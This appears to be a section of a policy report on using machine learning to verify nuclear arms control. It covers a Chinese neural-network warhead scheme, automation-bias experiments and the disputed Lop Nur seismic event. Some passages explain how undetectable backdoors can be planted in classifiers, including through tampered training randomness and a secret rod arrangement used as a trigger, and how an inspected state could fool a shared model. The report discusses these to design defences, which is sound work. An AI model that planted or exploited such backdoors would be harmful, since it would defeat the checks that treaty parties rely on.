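Examining the model may not expose the trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier that testers can't detect from its inputs and outputs. For some types of model, testers can't detect it even with the weights and training data. The attacker can even follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this theoretical work, which shows what a skilled attacker could do but not that anyone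 has done it to a verification instrument. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers an American research programme on hidden triggers, concludes that robust security requires defences at every stage of a model's supply chain.

Training data are another problem because real warhead measurements are secret. Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, avoided the need for them by simulating arbitrary combinations of nuclear material and shielding. Their model also serves as an information barrier. Each gamma ray changes a set of running totals by amounts that depend on its energy, and the instrument stores only the totals. A neural network uses these to decide whether the material is weapons-grade. The best version reduced 8,127 energy readings to 1,024 totals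 and was 86 per cent accurate on simulated spectra, compared with 89 per cent for a model without this protection.

Human analysts couldn't identify any of the spectra that the researchers reconstructed from the totals. That is encouraging, but the researchers had not yet proved that nobody could recover the original spectra, because they used only one standard reconstruction method. An adversary could train a second network on the same kind of simulated data to infer the contents.

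The accuracy is also too low for a treaty. If the 14 per cent error rate applied equally to both classes, the detector would reject 14 of every 100 genuine warheads. The simulations also left out counting noise. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues claim over 90 per cent accuracy in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, a summary of the wider project. Even at 99 per cent, a state presenting 1,500 genuine warheads would have about 15 rejected. The network's output would not include a reason, and the state could not prove the warheads were genuine without revealing their design.

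Sharing the model with the inspected state would let its experts look for leaks and biases. But they could also use it to design a fake that passes, as a red team with a full copy could.

### The Chinese warhead scheme

In April 2025, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published the most ambitious proposal of this kind, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*. It would replace the golden copy with a neural network. The scheme starts from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one side prove a claim without revealing anything else.

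Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the idea to warheads using bubble detectors, tubes in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. Suppose a tube holds at most 100 bubbles and a golden copy would produce 62. The inspected state secretly preloads the tube with 38. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 100 in every tube, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves some tubes below 100. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key aspects of this protocol.

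Lyu and colleagues object that inspectors can't be sure the golden copy is genuine, and that it only works for warheads of the same design. Their alternative has these steps:

1. The inspected state declares its nuclear material. Both sides use the declaration to simulate many real and fake components, train a network on the results and seal the software.
2. They jointly prepare numbered plastic rods and bubble detectors, and the inspecting party picks some at random to check.
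3. The inspected state inserts rods into a polyethylene screen with 400 holes, in an arrangement that it keeps secret.
4. The inspecting party turns on a neutron source. The neutrons split uranium-235 in the warhead, and the neutrons from these fissions scatter in the screen before they reach the tubes.
5. The inspecting party enters the counts into the network, which returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

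The only design published in full is a simplified warhead from the open literature, with 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The researchers lowered the share of uranium-235 from about 96 to 49 per cent in one fake and removed 4 kg of the uranium in another. Both fakes produced visibly fewer neutrons.

The network learns to recognise whether there is enough uranium-235 for a chain reaction, so it classifies loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if their mass and enrichment match those of one. Lyu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method protects the warhead's design. But it also means that a state could present loose uranium as a dismantled warhead and keep the actual warhead.

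### What the paper demonstrates

The paper is a simulation study, but the press described it as closer to a working system. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, includes several claims that the paper doesn't support.

| Press claim | What the paper contains |
|---|---|
| The first AI-driven solution for arms control verification | No such comparison; Komkov and colleagues had published a related model in 2023 |
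| Millions of virtual components | A large library of simulations, with no number given |
| Extremely high accuracy | No accuracy figure or error rate |
| Chance of deception close to zero after several rounds | A calculation for an analogy, not for warheads |
| Tells real warheads from decoys | Sorts simulated objects by their fissile material |

Outsiders can't repeat the work, because Lyu and colleagues withhold some of the warhead designs and all the designs for loose material. They also don't describe the size of the network, and they give the number of tubes as 1,024 in one place and 256 in another. Since the fakes emit so many fewer neutrons, a simple threshold on the total count might have caught them too, but Lyu and colleagues don't test one.

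The fakes it describes are also fairly easy to detect. None uses extra uranium to compensate for low enrichment, although about 24 kg enriched to 49 per cent would contain as much uranium-235 as the real component. A cheating state would presumably try something like this early on.

The claim about repeated rounds comes from a standard analogy in which someone proves that they know the password to a door inside a ring-shaped cave. A verifier outside calls out which way the person should return. Without the password, the person has a 1 in 2 chance of being on the correct side each time, so the chance of succeeding 16 times in a row is 1 in 65,536. Warhead measurements are different because a fake that fools the network behind one screen will probably fool it behind others. The researchers trained the network to give the same answer whatever the arrangement of rods.

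Repetition could also weaken the protection of secrets. Without a screen, the counts show the warhead's round shape. One screen hides it, but the inspecting party sees the counts from every round and could average them. Averaging 16 rounds with independently arranged screens would reduce the variation caused by the screens to about a quarter, and the shape might start to reappear. Lyu and colleagues don't calculate how much the counts reveal.

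Because the inspected state controls the rods, it could also use them to trigger a backdoor. If 240 of the 400 holes contain rods, there are more than 10¹¹⁵ possible arrangements, and any one of them could be the trigger. The trigger would have to survive neutron scattering, which may be difficult, but no tester could try every arrangement. It would be safer for the inspected state to prepare many sealed screens and for the inspecting party to choose among them.

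### Better monitoring and better spying

Governments may reject even a well-designed instrument because access for monitoring can also expose their weaknesses. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Jane Vaynman concludes that more effective monitoring can therefore make an agreement less attractive. Satellites largely avoid this problem because they observe the same things with or without a treaty, whereas inspections require a state to grant access that the other side would not otherwise have.

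A state can accept access more easily if it has what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that both sides can limit what a tool collects and prove that the limit works. A fixed camera has an agreed resolution and line of sight, but a human inspector can look around and remember. AI does badly by this standard because the inspected state can't easily tell what a model might infer from harmless-looking data. To reassure that state, the inspecting party would have to reveal algorithms that it may also use for other military purposes. Vaynman expects AI to help with agreements that need no access and hinder agreements that require it.

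An inspected state also has to consider what future models could infer from stored data. A War on the Rocks article about limits on AI training therefore proposes "filterability" as a design requirement. The instrument should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, it is unproven that monitoring could meet this requirement against a determined state.

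Sharing satellite images can reveal how good the satellites are. In 1979 U.S. officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites and would use them to hide weapons better. Members of Congress questioned whether the United States could still verify the SALT II agreement. Commercial images avoid most of this risk because the other side can buy them too.

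A model may retain traces of its training images, so a government will probably refuse to share one that it trained on classified images. Training for a joint model should therefore start with commercial or simulated images, even if a secret national model performs better.

### Five ways to build agreement

| Approach | What it provides | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development | Both sides know the design | Shared mistakes; both know the weaknesses |
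| Open code and simulated data | Anyone can repeat the training | Simulator errors; evaders can practise |
| Cryptographic commitment | Proof that the model file is unchanged | The agreed version may already be flawed |
| Random choice among duplicates | A deterrent to altering individual devices | A flaw present in every copy |
| Separate national models | Each side keeps its model secret | No way to settle disagreements |

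Joint development has been tried the most in practice. Britain and Norway began developing a simple, fairly cheap information barrier together in 2007, according to their working paper published by the United Nations (2010). Vaynman recommends building AI tools jointly, because neither side is likely to believe the other's assurances about a finished product.

For a trained model, the two sides should also jointly generate the random numbers used in training. Each side picks a secret number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the number does. They then reveal both numbers and combine them into a seed for the training. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't control the seed. This blocks an attacker who relies on tampering with the random numbers, but not one who has tampered with the data.

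Each side can retrain the model and compare the results if the code and simulated data are open, like those for estimating the yields of very small nuclear tests. Rounding differences between chips can make the retrained model files differ slightly, so the parties also have to agree on the hardware and software. Publication also lets independent researchers find errors that both governments missed.

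A cryptographic commitment applies the same kind of hash to the finished model. Both sides record the hash, and inspectors check it before each measurement. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. Inspectors still need to know that the device is running the committed model and that the sensor's readings are genuine. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) look for an alternative to the custom hardware that most barriers need in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that a committed model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the measurement, but they can't show that the object in front of the sensor was a warhead.

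MacArthur and colleagues favour having the inspected state certify several identical devices, from which the inspecting party randomly chooses one for the measurement and at least one to take apart at home. If the inspected state has altered five of ten devices and inspectors take one home, there is a 28 per cent chance that they use an altered device and take home a clean one, so the cheating succeeds. If they take three home, the state does best by altering only two, and its chance of success falls to 13 per cent.

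These figures hold only if inspectors recognise an altered device and nobody swaps devices after the choice. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding all the devices can be cumbersome and expensive. The method also does not protect against a backdoor in the agreed model, because all ten devices contain it.

Separate national models suit data that both sides may see, such as commercial images and seismic records. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization already works in a similar way, distributing its data and leaving each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. To stop either side from changing its answer after seeing the other's, both could publish hashes of their results before revealing them. They could also show that their models are competent by testing them on images with known answers. Neither measure would stop a government from lying about what its model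 found in a real case.

For a measurement inside a weapons site, the parties could combine the first four approaches by training a small model together on open simulated data, recording its hash, loading it onto ten devices and choosing among them at random. This would make secret changes after the agreement much harder, but it would not correct errors in a simulator that both sides wrongly trusted. Before accepting that risk, they should check whether they need a neural network at all. Where a simple count is enough, as in the experiment by Kowitt and colleagues, both sides have much less to check if the instrument has no trained model.

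## Measuring how far reviewers over-trust the output

A regime's real miss rate depends on both the detector and its human reviewers. Reviewers can lower it by finding violations that the model missed, or raise it by dismissing real alarms. Over-trust, which the research literature calls automation bias, means accepting an automated output without the checking it needs. Under-trust means rejecting a correct output.

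Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories report in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the IAEA's safeguards department has zero tolerance for misses in some uses of machine learning. No model can guarantee zero misses, so the department would need people to find whatever the model missed. The same group has run the main experiments on how well people do this. The experiments address nuclear safeguards, but most participants were online workers with no inspection experience.

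### Searching for a letter T

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024). They asked people to look for a T among ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The other letters had off-centre crossbars, which made them look a little like an L. Each person saw 120 images, 60 per cent of which contained a true T, and clicked "present" or "absent" without learning whether the answer was right.

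The researchers simulated the model's output by drawing blue boxes on the images, which let them control how often it was wrong. They told participants that the boxes might not always be accurate. A wrong output could be a false alarm (a box around the wrong letter in an image without a T), a miss (no box in an image with a T), or both (a box around the wrong letter in an image with a T elsewhere).

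| Experiment | What the researchers varied | People analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; no boxes | 37 |
| 2 | Model accuracy, from 50 to 95% | 208 |
| 3 | The mix of false alarms and misses | 587 |
| 4 | Instructions about which images mattered most | 303 |
| 5 | Instructions about which model errors to look for | 300 |

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, and earned two dollars each. The researchers excluded anyone who failed several attention checks or scored below 60 per cent, a score a person could reach by clicking "present" every time, so the results describe the more careful participants.

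Without boxes, people classified 80 per cent of the images correctly and found 74 per cent of the Ts. An earlier paper by Gastelum and colleagues gave these figures as 79 and 72 per cent. With boxes, people in Experiment 2 averaged 87 per cent accuracy when the model was right half the time and 97 per cent when it was right 95 per cent of the time. Matzen and colleagues conclude that even a weak model can help people with a difficult search.

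The benefit of weak models may be smaller than these figures suggest. Experiment 2 admitted only workers with a strong record on the website, while Experiment 1 and the later experiments had no such requirement. In the later experiments, people using a model that was 70 per cent accurate scored between 80 and 91 per cent, a gain of zero to 11 points, depending on the types of error and the instructions.

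People added surprisingly little to the accuracy of a good model. Someone who clicked "present" whenever there was a box, without looking at any letters, would have scored 93 per cent with the 90-per-cent model. This score is above 90 because a misplaced box in an image with a T still leads to the right answer. Participants using that model in Experiments 4 and 5 averaged between 91 and 94 per cent, while the more experienced workers in Experiment 2 scored 96 per cent.

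### Noticing the model's errors

People noticed false alarms much more often than misses. With the 80-per-cent model in Experiment 2, they rejected 97 per cent of the false alarms but found only 67 per cent of the unmarked Ts. With the 90-per-cent model, these figures fell to 89 and 52 per cent. A person can reject a false alarm by looking at one letter but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked T.

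People without boxes had found 74 per cent of the Ts, even though they were the less experienced group. Over-trust probably explains the difference. Across all conditions with a 90-per-cent model, people found between 26 and 52 per cent of the unmarked Ts, so they usually missed more than half.

The evidence that people notice fewer errors as a model improves is weaker. The pattern was clear in Experiment 2 but less so in the later ones. A better model makes fewer errors to measure, and many participants with the 90-per-cent model saw only four unmarked Ts. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, 2020), a set of slides, reports an earlier experiment that also found less harm. People found 75 per cent of the Ts in images where the box was missing, about the same as without a model. They did worse, at 68 per cent, only when a box marked the wrong letter.

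In Experiment 2, halving the model's misses reduced the number of Ts left unfound by only about a quarter, because people overlooked a larger share of the Ts that the better model missed. The 80-per-cent model left eight Ts in images with no box, and the average person failed to find 2.6 of them. The 90-per-cent model left four, and the average person failed to find 1.9.

Participants who overestimated the model's accuracy also caught fewer of its errors. With the 50-per-cent model, they correctly classified 67 per cent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Overconfidence in the model may have made them careless, or they may have overestimated it because they noticed few errors.

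### The effect on the overall miss rate

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of violations, and reviewers accept all its true alarms. The overall miss rate then depends on how many of the missed violations the reviewers find:

overall miss rate = detector's miss rate × (1 − share of missed violations that reviewers find)

| What reviewers do | Violations missed overall |
|---|---|
| Find 74% of unmarked violations, as people did without a model | 1.3% |
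| Find 40% (assumed) | 3% |
| Stop looking | 5% |

With the 26 to 52 per cent that Matzen and colleagues measured for a 90-per-cent model, the overall miss rate would be between 2.4 and 3.7 per cent.

A better detector can make overall results worse if people rely on it more. Suppose a developer cuts the detector's miss rate from 5 to 2 per cent, and reviewers who used to find 74 per cent of the violations it missed stop looking. The overall miss rate then rises from 1.3 to 2 per cent. Nothing that drastic happened in the letter experiments, where people using better models always did better overall.

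In most systems, though, reviewers see only the images that the detector flags. They cannot catch what it misses, so the overall miss rate is at least 5 per cent however careful they are. Whoever designed the procedure, rather than the reviewers, decided to trust the detector.

### Why rare violations are harder to find

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage scans for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30 per cent when only one scan in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner, and they need stronger evidence to decide that a target is present.

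A model can make targets much rarer in the unflagged images that people check. With the 90-per-cent model in Experiment 2, one in 12 of the images without a box contained a T. In the earlier example of 10,000 satellite images a month, of which one shows a violation, a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate would leave one violation in about 200,000 unflagged images. A reviewer who examined all of them would come across a missed violation about once every 20 months.

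Nobody has measured how many violations people would find at that rate. But if lowering the rate from one in two to one in a hundred can quadruple the share that people miss, the 26 to 52 per cent in the letter experiments is probably too high for real verification, and the 40 per cent assumed in the table could be too high as well.

Motivation may partly make up for this. Matzen and colleagues call their participants' lack of motivation a major limitation, since nothing depended on the answers. An analyst looking for a hidden enrichment plant has a much stronger reason to be careful, but has to stay careful for months or years, while the letter task was a single sitting of 120 images.

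### Experts and novices

The Sandia team also tried a task closer to safeguards work, in which people looked for cooling towers with the curved, narrow-waisted shape common at nuclear power plants. The images were real photographs, and the distractors included windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam. As before, the researchers drew the boxes themselves to simulate a model's output, this time making it correct 80 per cent of the time. They compared online workers with a small number of nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia.

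Gastelum and colleagues found that wrong boxes from the model misled novices, who did worse with them than with no model. Specialists did no worse with wrong outputs than without a model, and both groups did better when the outputs were correct. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that novices also relied on the model more than specialists did for the most difficult images.

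The result for specialists is encouraging but weak, because a moderate loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed in such a small group. The task also suited them, since anyone who works with nuclear power knows what a cooling tower looks like. Gastelum and colleagues expect that inspectors will sometimes have to assess unfamiliar technology and may then decide more like novices. A covert site is a likely place for this.

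The two tasks also differed in which errors reduced people's accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that false alarms did so only with the most accurate models when people looked for letters, but even with models that were 80 per cent accurate when they looked for cooling towers. People can tell at a glance whether the letter in a box is a T, but a novice may not know whether the tower in a box is the right kind. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends testing the effects of a model's errors in the setting where people will use it. For a detector of covert buildings, the test would need image analysts looking for buildings.

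### Explanations can make over-trust worse

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for over-trust, because a reviewer who knows why the model gave an answer should be better able to judge it. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), the best test with professionals in this field, found the opposite. It studied Sandia staff whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information. In their work, as in verification, the more serious error is to miss something that is there.

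In the first experiment, 14 of these reviewers each read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system. Half came with a correct suggestion from a model, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. When one model wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and supported the label with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words, the reviewers' accuracy was 25 per cent lower than without a suggestion. (Sandia withheld the actual accuracy for security reasons.) When another model gave the same wrong label without supporting details, accuracy did not fall significantly.

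Stites and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it comes with more information. They say this agrees with earlier work, including *Sage Advice?*, an experiment on spam e-mail by Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues. The evidence is still limited, because each reviewer saw only four classified excerpts with wrong suggestions. The two types of suggestion also came from different kinds of model, so the extra information may not have been the only difference between them.

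In a second experiment, seven reviewers worked with whole documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive version of the classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they needed by 42 per cent. Wrong suggestions made no clear difference, but the uncertainty was very large because there were only seven reviewers. The reviewers were more confident when they wrongly accepted an "unclassified" suggestion than when they rightly overruled one. If this holds generally, asking reviewers how sure they are won't reveal which of them are over-trusting the model.

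### Confidence scores and instructions

Showing the model's confidence next to each box helps only a little. In *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared accurate confidence values with random values, values that were consistently too high or too low, and no values at all. Random values probably harmed performance. Accurate and consistently biased values were probably both better than none for keeping people accurate over time, but accurate values were no better than biased ones.

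One possible reason is that people use the values only to compare one box with another, and a consistent bias leaves the order unchanged. Calibration still matters for choosing a threshold and for reporting how strong the evidence is, but a developer can't assume that better calibration will make reviewers more accurate.

Instructions had mixed effects in Experiments 4 and 5. Warning people specifically that the model might miss a T did not help, and they found only 30 to 32 per cent of the unmarked Ts. People given a general warning to look out for errors did slightly better, finding 35 to 41 per cent. The most effective instruction was that correctly identifying the images *without* a T was the most important part of the task, which people apparently took as a reason to search the images that had no box. With the 70-per-cent model, people given this instruction found 51 per cent of the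 unmarked Ts, compared with 28 per cent for people told only to classify everything correctly.

With the 90-per-cent model, the same instruction raised the share of unmarked Ts that people found only from 30 to 38 per cent, so people still missed most of them even with the best wording.

### Rejecting correct alarms

People rarely under-trusted the output in the letter experiments. Even with the model that was wrong half the time, they gave the right answer on almost 99 per cent of the images where its output was correct. A quick look at the letter in the box was enough to confirm a correct output.

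Verification alarms are harder to confirm, and nearly all of them will be false if violations are rare. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand new roofs as farm buildings will probably look less carefully at the next one. Matzen and colleagues cite research finding that frequent false alarms make people less willing to act on a system's alerts than frequent misses do. In one such experiment, by Dixon and colleagues, people doing two tasks at once became slower and made more errors, even when the alerts were accurate.

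Wrongly dismissing true alarms can do more damage than over-trusting the detector. If a detector catches 95 per cent of violations and reviewers dismiss a fifth of its true alarms, the regime loses 19 per cent of all violations. Over-trusting reviewers who never look for violations the detector missed would lose at most the other 5 per cent.

In other fields, people who use a model often do worse than the model would alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. This happens when people overrule correct outputs more often than they correct wrong ones. These examples don't show that a regime should remove its reviewers, because those models were trained on plenty of real examples, and a detector of covert weapons work may be much less accurate than its tests suggest.

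Under-trust also complicates the Sandia team's main practical advice, which is to lower a model's threshold so that it misses less and raises more false alarms. Gastelum and colleagues recommend this because people find false alarms easier to correct, but they add that too many would lead users to ignore the model. Experiment 3 gives the advice some support. With a 90-per-cent model, people noticed 50 per cent of the false alarms when these made up a third of its errors, and 89 per cent when they made up two thirds. The share of unmarked Ts they found also rose, from 26 to 44 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

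Even in that condition, only about one box in ten was wrong, whereas 99 in 100 alarms in the satellite example are false. A few false alarms may keep reviewers alert, but these experiments provide no evidence that they would stay alert when almost every alarm is false.

### Military decisions and language models

The Sandia experiments measure how people search images. Other studies test national security decisions more directly, though mostly with members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more over-trusted it, and over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore move staff from slightly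 distrusting AI to over-trusting it.

Kahn also co-wrote *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a set of case studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One covers the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the Army had trained its crews to trust a largely automatic process. CSET contrasts this with the US Navy's Aegis system and argues that an organisation's training and doctrine affect how much its people over-trust a machine. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training and doctrine, because the two systems have different jobs. Patriot crews also had very little time to decide, whereas a treaty analyst can usually wait for another image.

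More recent experiments have tested professionals with language models, mainly in medicine. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Errors in half the cases is an unrealistically high rate, but it should also have made the errors easier to notice.

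Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that concluded that good AI performance and brief training are not enough to make a system safe. The researchers recommend testing the model and its users together to see how people respond when the model performs well, moderately and badly. Most evaluations of detectors test only the model.

Personality also seems to affect how far people trust the output. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment at Beijing Normal University on how sceptical 1,000 students were of ChatGPT's answers. The students' general willingness to think hard influenced their scepticism more than their wish to find out whether a particular answer was accurate.

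There appear to be no published experiments of arms control analysts using current language models. Such a model could cause more over-trust than a blue box does, because it can write a fluent paragraph on why a building is probably a warehouse. The document reviewers at Sandia did worse when a wrong answer came with more supporting detail. A model might also help, for example by listing what would distinguish the warehouse from an enrichment hall. Results for doctors can't show which effect would be larger for image analysts.

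### Officials who see only a summary

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who can see the data, which officials deciding how to respond to an alarm usually can't. They may receive one sentence that an analyst wrote after looking at the model's output, such as "probable undeclared launcher, high confidence". People in the letter task corrected false alarms by looking inside the box, but an official who has only a summary can't make that check.

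The most relevant experiments come from public administration. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared how readily people in the Netherlands followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found that neither members of the public nor 1,345 civil servants deferred more to the algorithm. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because an algorithm that helped to accuse families of benefit fraud had just caused a national scandal. People can also over-trust an algorithm by giving it the same weight as a more reliable expert.

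In one of their public samples, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. In verification, an official with a similar bias would accept alarms about a rival state and doubt alarms about an ally, but nobody seems to have tested for this.

The form of a summary can also change decisions. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes experiments in which people imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire and decided whether to evacuate, with real money depending on the outcome. People were more likely to leave when they saw the probability of losing the cabin as a grid of icons than when they saw the same probability as a number, and more likely still when the icons were houses instead of squares. An official might likewise react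 more strongly to a map with a site shaded in red than to a sentence giving the same probability.

No published study seems to measure how often officials act on a false alarm or dismiss a real one in a treaty dispute. Researchers could start by giving serving officials the same alarm in several versions, with and without the false-alarm rate, the analyst's doubts and the original image. They could then record who asks for more evidence before recommending an accusation.

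## Turning an alarm into a finding

A finding is a formal conclusion by an authorised body about whether a state complied. Before an alarm can lead to a finding, several people have to review it, discarding nearly all alarms without losing the rare true one. No arms control body appears to have published a complete procedure for reviewing alarms from a machine-learning detector, but nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons investigations, medicine and airport security offer parts of one.

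A recent American accusation against China shows how hard the later steps can be. Officials presented a seismic record rather than a detector's output, but anyone who received an alarm about the same signal would face the same questions.

### The alleged test at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had only expressed "concerns" about activity at places including Lop Nur, where China used to test. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy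 reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, described the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He was presumably ruling out a mining blast, which usually uses many charges.

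The test-ban organisation was much less certain. In a statement of 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Their estimated locations are about 59 km apart. The network can currently identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the organisation could not assess their cause from these data alone.

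NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a small signal at the same time and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as in an explosion, but earthquakes sometimes show the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation as of 17 February. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

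### How far a classifier could have settled it

A neural network trained to separate explosions from earthquakes would have added little here, because it would have used the same faint recording, and its error rates for such a small event would be high and hard to measure. If it labelled 80 per cent of such explosions correctly and 20 per cent of such earthquakes wrongly, an "explosion" label would multiply the odds of an explosion by four. An analyst who started at 10 per cent would move to 31 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent would move to 80. Two governments with different secret intelligence could therefore both accept the classifier's output and still disagree about whether the event was an explosion.

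Even a perfect label would not have shown that an explosion was nuclear. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of recordings from a region that includes Lop Nur and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on June 22. He infers from their timing that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. At that rate, about ten a day, a detector that correctly flagged every blast could raise well over a thousand alarms a year about lawful work.

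Kitov used cross-correlation, which slides the recording of a known event along new data and looks for a match. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than standard processing, but it works best close to the known event. Kitov's known events came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so his search was better suited to finding repeated earthquakes and mine blasts than a nuclear test. Recordings of old tests might work better. Liang cites a 2020 report by two American specialists which suggests that, at known test sites, such recordings could reveal new explosions down to a few tons. Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, maps ten documented Chinese tests from 1990 to 1996, which is very few for training a network, though cross-correlation needs only one good recording.

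Depth can rule out an explosion, because nobody can place a bomb 10 km down, but it didn't help here either. The US Geological Survey listed a stronger event in the region, about 80 minutes later, at a depth of 10 km, while the test-ban organisation's bulletin put what is apparently the same event at the surface. Both are probably default values, which agencies enter when they can't measure the depth.

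The yield is just as uncertain. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that magnitude 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons without a cavity. If that figure were 20 tons, the real yield would be 100 to 200 tons in a tunnel-shaped cavity, which Kitov says reduces the signal by a factor of five to ten. It would be 400 to 800 tons in a large cavity in hard rock, where the factor is 20 to 40 according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. The largest reduction recorded in salt is a factor of 70, which would imply 1,400 tons. Liang says China tested in granite and other rock, but Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as built into a salt lake.

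Automated comparison is more useful for stronger signals. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur produced a signal roughly a hundred times larger. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past tests.

Better examples may help with small events. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing China allegedly conducts. The experiment gives developers a known example of a muffled explosion, though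 one set off in American rock.

### Review at the desk

The time the procedure takes is easiest to estimate for the earlier example of 10,000 satellite images a month. The hours below are assumptions, except where the test-ban treaty sets a limit. A full-time analyst works about 150 hours a month.

| Step | Staff | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of 600 images, 5 minutes each | 50 hours a month | Days |
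| Preparing 10 seeded images | 20 hours a month | None added |
| Second reading of the same images | 50 hours a month | Days |
| Another sensor, 10 cases at 8 hours each | 80 hours a month, plus the data | Days to weeks |
| Request for explanation | Diplomats, lawyers, a technical adviser | 48 hours under the test-ban treaty; years in some disputes |
| Access to the site | Up to 40 inspectors, plus support | Up to 130 days under the test-ban treaty |
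| Decision | Delegations and secretariat | Days to months |

The desk work adds up to 200 hours, or one and a third analysts.

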